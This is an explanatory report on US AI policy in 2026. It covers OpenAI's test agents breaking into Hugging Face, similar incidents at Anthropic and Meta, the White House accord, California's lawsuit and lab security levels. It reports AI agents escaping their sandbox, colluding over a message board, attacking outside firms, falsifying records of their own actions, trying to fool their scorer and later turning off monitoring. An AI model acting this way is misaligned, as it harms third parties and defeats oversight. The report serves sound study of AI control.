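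Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts. But it objected that a narrow jailbreak met no reasonable standard for a recall. If one were enough, no developer could keep a model on the market, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

### How voluntary the system is in December 2026

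Testing remains legally voluntary. CAISI's agreements depend on companies' consent, the June order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and the bills that would make testing compulsory have not passed. A separate accord with leading developers relies largely on the companies' own boards and auditors. Its signatories met officials on 3 December to set deadlines.

In practice, the leading American developers of closed models have had less freedom. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, described the August arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime". That description was close to accurate for two launches in June. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to foreigners without a licence, and OpenAI needed the government's agreement for each early customer of GPT-5.6.

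There is less evidence about later releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September to approved business users and planned a version with extra cyber safeguards for paying customers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* attributes the precautions to OpenAI's own rating of the model as "critical" and mentions no government review. A review may have gone unreported, since the framework is confidential and a company has little reason to announce that it took part. GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale in November. No public evidence shows the government choosing individual customers after the summer.

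The present arrangement differs from licensing in more than its lack of a statute, because licensing also protects the applicant. A company that meets published conditions can expect a licence and can usually appeal a refusal. Anthropic apparently had the government's approval for Fable 5 but had to take it offline three days later. For a developer planning a launch, this arrangement may be worse than a law that required approval.

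The pressure is also uneven. A small company, or one that publishes its model weights, can release models without hearing from the federal government unless a release causes alarm. A leading developer can legally decline to submit its next model, but it would then launch knowing that the Commerce Department has claimed the power to cut off all foreign users in one evening, and that the last company to face that claim chose to negotiate.

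## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in: when the test does the damage

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The US government had worried in June about what customers might do with the newest models, but no customer was involved in this break-in. Hugging Face announced it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

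### What OpenAI was testing, and what the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a piece of software with a particular vulnerability and must write a working exploit, which lets it read a hidden "flag". As is common in such tests, OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards in its customers' versions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

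Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but all of them could reach a shared internal service for installing software. Agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to get onto the internet, and they also used the service to leave messages for one another.

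Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Along the way they misused an account at a second company, which OpenAI has not named, and an application that someone was running on the cloud platform Modal. Nobody had told them to attack any of these. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network and had gained full control of one group of machines there by 19 July. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data.

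### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives most of these dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service; staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
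| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making fixes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors after the break-in with the incident in mind.

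The entry for 27 June is more damaging than the missing monitors because it shows that staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in. They traced it to the right agents and knew the agents were using the service to communicate and move around the network, yet let the run continue. A better alert would not have helped much if staff had no rule for when to stop a run. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to the early signs. After the July crash, the leaders of the response did not realise how far the agents were cooperating, although an internal team had seen some of this cooperation in May.

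### What METR could see

OpenAI asked METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The main findings were:

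- About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.
- About 7% of the transcripts contain places where an agent falsified the record of its own actions, in what looked like small trials.

METR concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to look for other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way, which nobody could do for an impossible task. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

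OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. They could have submitted the flags they already had.

A developer can keep answer keys off the internet, but an agent trying to learn how its grader works still has a reason to search any system that might hold a clue, including the developer's own. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, reasoning that the shared research would help everyone on the board, though a few refused.

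METR's report has limits, most of which it lists itself. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The agreed questions did not cover the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own network, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes any important removals. METR could not run the main model. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the attackers had run on that same model. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied but could not rule it out.

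The counts and the broad account of the agents' motives still look sound, because the agents stated their aims at length and METR could match the board's messages to the transcripts. But the investigation did not cover whether OpenAI ran its tests responsibly.

### Anthropic, Meta and a shared supplier

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

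The three cases differed in how the models responded to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered that this might be the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation.
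- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service during a test (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a second, smaller incident (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). In OpenAI's test too, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

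In one respect, these numbers make the problem look more widespread than it was. Anthropic's cases, Meta's and OpenAI's second all happened in tests built by one supplier, the security firm Irregular, which had mistakenly left the internet connected. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, had to break out of their test environment. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures added less independent evidence than they seemed to.

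All three developers, however, tested models they knew could hack without watching closely enough to notice at the time that the models had reached real targets. Anthropic learned of its cases from old records, and Meta from its supplier. Even at AISI, agents acted against real people during a test of Claude Mythos 5.

### How to run such a test safely

The incidents suggest five rules for a careful tester. None is technically exotic, and OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of all five.

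Developers should test the isolation of their test environments. OpenAI had checked its environment before the incident, but the check did not account for agents that could find new flaws in that environment. The company now puts two separate layers of network controls around high-risk tests and is building tools that use its own models to attack the barriers regularly. Anthropic requires outside testers to use sealed environments and stress-test them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*.

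**Tests need live monitoring and someone with the duty to stop them.** OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This directly addresses the failure of 27 June by making stopping the default. Anthropic has built a classifier that can block an escape attempt as it happens and alert a person.

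However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this type, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. But Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

**Tests should not be able to reach third parties.** OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from the internet, directly or through another service, and lets them use only stored copies of web material. Testers can also take simpler precautions, such as checking that no real company has the fictional target's name and telling the model which systems it may attack. None of Anthropic's prompts told the model which systems it could attack. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a broader promise that models will not access systems in unintended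 ways.

**Developers should tell victims quickly.** OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its test agents to the attack, and Anthropic contacted its victims three days after identifying the cases. By then Hugging Face had been dealing with the attack for a week, and one of Anthropic's break-ins was about three months old. Prompt notice helps little if discovery is slow, so this rule depends on live monitoring. OpenAI's new response plan covers who coordinates such notices but sets no deadline for them.

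**Outsiders should investigate these incidents.** Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from employees. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers examine the worst, according to The Decoder.

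Meta has committed to less. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta attributes the error to Irregular and promises a full retrospective but announces no change to its own testing. Irregular said it was preparing a paper on how to contain models during cyber tests.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also quotes Bonta blaming an internal culture that puts growth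 and rapid development ahead of safety.

No statute specifies how a developer must isolate a model under test, and state incident-reporting laws mostly govern what happens after an incident. California therefore relies on two general kinds of claim, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. To win on the statements, the state must show that they were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular customer lost money.

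The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, affecting a community or a considerable number of people. A court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The confirmed victims are a small number of organisations, so the state relies heavily on the risk to everyone else. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported more than 80 cases in testing where agents had slipped out of its control, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also says that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Much will also depend on whether the court considers the value of testing in general or of unsafe testing. Testing has obvious social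 value, since OpenAI used it to decide which safeguards its models needed. The state argues that unsafe testing has little, because OpenAI could have run the same tests behind better barriers.

OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen what the agents did because they used flaws nobody knew about. That argument is reasonable for May but much weaker for 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the service meant to help contain them.

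The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty could reach $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. Counting every misled user would produce a far larger sum. The order to change practices probably matters most, since a judge could in effect write the testing rules that legislators have not.

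OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the published reports and strengthened safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The comparison is partly fair, but the known incidents at Anthropic and Meta involved access that a supplier had left open, and neither company is known to have let a test continue after an alert like the one on 27 June. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

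### Candour after the event

The companies' defenders can argue that a company that cared only about speed would have done less. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims had not noticed, paused outside cyber testing for about a month and moved some 150 product engineers to security work. OpenAI locked away the model responsible and paused some of its most important training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also published its agents' reasoning and its own staff's mistakes in embarrassing detail.

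Anthropic also became more critical of its own models over time. In July it called its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later withdrew that view after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Few companies volunteer a correction that makes their product look worse, and Microsoft took months to correct a less damaging error after its 2023 breach.

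But most of this evidence concerns what the companies did after they were caught or saw a rival caught. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. Before that, both companies were testing increasingly capable models with barriers designed for weaker ones. The disclosures are good evidence of the companies' honesty, but the people whose systems the agents entered needed prevention, and the disclosures are poor evidence of that.

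The lawsuit may also make the next disclosure less frank, since OpenAI's own report supplies some of the best evidence against the company. METR had a similar worry, and acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. Bonta complains that OpenAI has disclosed too little and left detailed questions from the attorney general's office unanswered. A legal duty to report such incidents would ease the problem, because companies would gain less by keeping quiet.

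Containment remains unsolved. In early October, more than a month after setting out its new monitoring rules, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

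## The White House accord of September 2026: self-policing with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page promise about how the companies would control their models. They called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. On 3 December the companies agreed dates for carrying it out.

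### Four layers, much like the checks on a company's accounts

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks. Publicly listed companies check their accounts in much the same way.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Counterpart in a listed company's finances |
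|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats; make sure models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Rules such as requiring two people to approve a large payment |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that staff fix any problems | The internal audit department |
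| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The accounting firm that audits the accounts |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure staff fix any problems | The audit committee |

For example, one internal control might be a monitor that alerts staff when an agent tries to leave its test environment. The checking team could stage escape attempts, count how many the monitor catches, and list any tests that run without it. The outside auditor would do the same with its own staged attempts, and the board committee would see both sets of results. A competent checking team should have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

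Auditing works in finance partly because of institutions outside the company. An independent board writes the accounting standards, so companies are not judged by their own rules. US law requires listed companies to have an audit and publish the auditor's opinion. Since 2002 an oversight board has inspected the auditors, and it can fine them. The accord provides none of this, and it does not say who may stop a launch or a training run while staff fix a problem. The board committee could presumably order a halt, but a committee that meets a few times a year would often be too slow.

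### Who signed

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea was Zuckerberg's. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives signed the accord, and that Huang gathered support among the guests.

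Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Executives from the chipmaker AMD and the data-analysis company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures of Microsoft and Amazon matter more, because both companies train their own general-purpose models and run the data centres that host many other companies' models. Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government test its models, so it does not object to outside scrutiny in general.

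The accord has no legal force, and Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the accord says companies "should" implement the four layers, but later says more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The accord also says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

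Its support for outside evaluators was a change for the administration. Officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Eastland also reports a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, five weeks before the midterm elections.

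### The dates agreed on 3 December

The September document contained no dates. The companies agreed on the deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
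| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The board meeting is the weakest of the five commitments, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it by that date, according to the White House wording reported by CNA (2026). None of the five dates is a deadline for finishing an audit.

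The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors will presumably apply are due. A company could use that month to ask its auditor for advice on the standards, which would probably improve them. But the auditor would then be checking its own advice, a conflict of interest that American law largely forbids in financial auditing.

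### The task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The other senior members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

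Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began work in mid-October by telling AI developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due in the first half of February 2027, shortly after the last of the companies' deadlines.

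Despite the warning, the task force had no stated power to enforce the accord when Trump created it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Clayton has said the task force will look at existing law and at what Congress could do.

The FTC can already act against deceptive business practices, and it has used that power against companies that broke public promises about privacy. A company that announced an independent audit and never had one might face a similar case. A case over the accord's vaguer wording would be harder to bring, and nothing suggests that Ferguson plans one.

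### What is still open

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common or government-appointed one. The accord does not define "independent", or specify whether a company may hire an auditor that also sells it other services or dismiss one whose findings it dislikes. The board committee's independence is also open to question at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

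Each company sets its own minimum standards, due in January, so two companies could both pass their audits even if one had much weaker controls. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can violate antitrust law, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) thought the government's backing of these meetings might ease that worry, writing in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

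Under the four layers, the auditor must report to the board committee, not to the public or the government. If the committee keeps a bad report to itself, outsiders may never learn of it. There is no penalty for breaking the accord or missing the December dates, so a company that does either risks only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. After the June directive against Anthropic, though, developers may take that displeasure seriously.

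### OpenAI's early start

OpenAI has taken the clearest public step towards meeting the December dates. In mid-November it announced agreements with four outside groups and said the work supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
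- METR will run separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults.

Apollo's and METR's tasks come closest to the audit the accord describes, because they test whether OpenAI's controls work. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is more like a consultant than an auditor.

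Some of this extends an old practice. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. Those evaluations mostly measured what a model could do. The new work also covers the company's own systems, and OpenAI has offered the evaluators source code, training data and conversations with its engineers. It has promised reports, but the missing standard is still a problem. OpenAI announced the work the same week California sued it, and the accord was probably not the only reason for the announcement.

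### What became of the 2023 promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

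In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, and awarded a point only if those documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

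The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The table gives the scores for the companies that signed the 2026 accord and the two largest that did not. The third column counts three indicators for protecting model weights: describing security practices for them, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting which staff can access them.

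| Company | Overall score | Points for protecting weights | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2 of 3 | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 of 3 | No |
| Meta | 67% | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| xAI | Made no commitments in 2023 | – | Yes |

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and none got all three. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the companies' scores add up to eight points out of 48, which is 17%. OpenAI was among the companies that published no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

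The accord tells companies to "empower" an internal team. The 2023 commitments used the same word for the teams that deal with misuse and harm, but only Google and Inflection published evidence that they had given such a team enough resources or authority.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a full description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Companies that made no image or audio models still got credit for labelling AI-generated images and sound, which raised the average. The study has no comparison with the period before the commitments, so even a high score does not show that signing changed anything. The study is good evidence that the public could not tell whether companies had kept their promises.

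Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each type of company and publicly verifiable, for example through a progress report after six months. The accord's December dates make it more precise than the 2023 list, but it does little to help the public verify its commitments.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later about 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that before a summit in Paris the following February, they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Each framework would set the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

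Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. METR counted twelve companies that had done so by the end of 2025, including all six that later signed the accord. xAI published a draft in time for the summit but finished the final version about three months after its own deadline, with no obvious consequence.

The promise to stop is much harder to check, because a company can change its framework before the promise takes effect. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, which seems to conflict with the spirit of the Seoul text, though rivals' promises may be no stronger in practice.

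On this record, the signatories will probably meet the deadlines for steps that outsiders can see. It is easy to confirm that a company has announced a plan, or that it has hired an auditor if it names the auditor. Outsiders will have little way of knowing whether "minimum internal standards" are in place on 31 January, or how much they require.

### The case for self-policing

Companies can act much faster than legislators. According to Stan, the idea for the accord came up over dinner the week before it was signed, and the last agreed date is 124 days after the signing. The EU proposed its Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, and the law's requirements for products start in December 2027.

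The companies also know their systems best. Few officials could say today which test would prove that a monitor catches a deceptive agent, and evaluators are still developing such tests. A law that fixed a method now might force companies to keep using it after better ones appeared, whereas the signatories can revise their standards at any meeting. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) that the accord aims to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

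Companies sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though it was under heavy public pressure at the time.

### The case against it

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. The race weakens any promise without penalties, because a company that delays a launch to fix a control can lose customers to a rival that skips the work. The signatories' joint promise reduces this pressure a little, but Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not part of it.

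Critics also object that the audited company pays the auditor. Financial auditing has the same arrangement, and its history supports the critics. American accountants largely supervised themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset its client. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the board that oversees auditors, banning most consulting for audit clients and making independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

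Some AI evaluators refuse payment. METR took no fee for examining OpenAI's agents in the summer. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's invitation, and METR acknowledged that this can affect how it writes its report.

Clayton has also offered finance as an example, telling The Wall Street Journal that regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. Those regulators could compel banks to comply, but many large banks' models still badly underestimated their losses before the 2008 crisis.

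Self-policing can include penalties. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that, before the accord, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who compared the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokerage firms fund that authority, which can fine or expel them under the SEC's supervision. A similar body for AI could draw on the companies' expertise and give auditors a common standard, but only if the government required developers to join. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Illinois lawmakers have made independent audits compulsory for the largest developers, starting in 2028.

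## How well AI labs protect themselves: the Anthropic intrusion and the OpenAI arrest of October 2026

The September accord asks companies to control what their models do. Companies also have to protect the models from theft, and two incidents in October 2026 gave outsiders a rare look at their security. Researchers from a startup got into Anthropic's business systems, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive conference room. Both companies said they had no sign that anyone had reached their model weights.

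### What a thief gets

Most of a developer's safeguards work only while the model runs on the developer's servers. Someone who stole the model's weights would run it without the classifiers or monitoring, and could train out its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

Theft defeats a staged release in the same way. Anthropic can vet every Glasswing partner, but vetting can't stop someone with a stolen copy of Mythos from using it. In June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer in one evening, but it could not have switched off a stolen copy.

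Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would still need suitable chips and would have to work out the model's architecture, though the weights may reveal much of it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

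AI labs have one natural advantage in protecting a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes. An engineer can't memorise them and walk out, as they could with a design idea.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

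| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Where the lab keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor sign-in, basic staff training | Inside the company, encrypted as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks | Outside security reviews, a bug-bounty programme, guarded data centres | Only on servers, never on laptops, with the encryption keys in a dedicated system |
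| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A programme against insider threats, sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of security | In central, restricted storage, on machines used for nothing else |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four independent layers | In isolated storage whose hardware limits how fast data can leave |
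| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection for executives, very few outside suppliers, eight independent layers | On a completely separate network, except for copies that serve customers |

The last column follows one measure, weight storage, from the lowest security level to the highest. Up to SL3, the lab mostly reduces the number of copies and the number of people near them. At SL4 it stops trusting software and relies on hardware to limit how fast data can leave, so a large model takes a long time to steal. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, the copying would take 23 days, and the lab would have a decent chance of noticing. That limit would still allow roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, so legitimate answers could get through.

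These numbers are only an illustration. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach when it wrote its report. The main obstacle is that customers use these models over the internet, and RAND did not believe off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

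The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A lab also can't average its scores, because excellent defences against hacking do nothing about a bribed employee or a forgotten second copy.

### What the labs aim for

Labs publish target security levels, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the levels they have reached are "not publicly stated anywhere".

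When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and governments that specifically target Anthropic, so it roughly matches SL3 on RAND's scale, except for the gap on insiders. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly. Its September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for a model that reaches its cyber threshold, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI described its programme as designed against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". Those threats range from SL3 to SL5, and the statement does not commit OpenAI to any of these levels.

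SL2 looks low for a model that could cause severe harm through hacking. It should stop opportunists, but a model like that would attract thieves willing to put in months of work.

There is little outside evidence on whether practice matches these targets. The FAR.AI speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, which would fail RAND's SL2 storage rule, but expected labs to scale this back. Wang and colleagues had found little published proof that companies protected their weights. The most concrete evidence came by accident in July, when OpenAI's own test agents took full control of a group of machines on its research network. Because those agents started inside the company, the episode is better evidence about defenses against insiders than about defenses against outside hackers.

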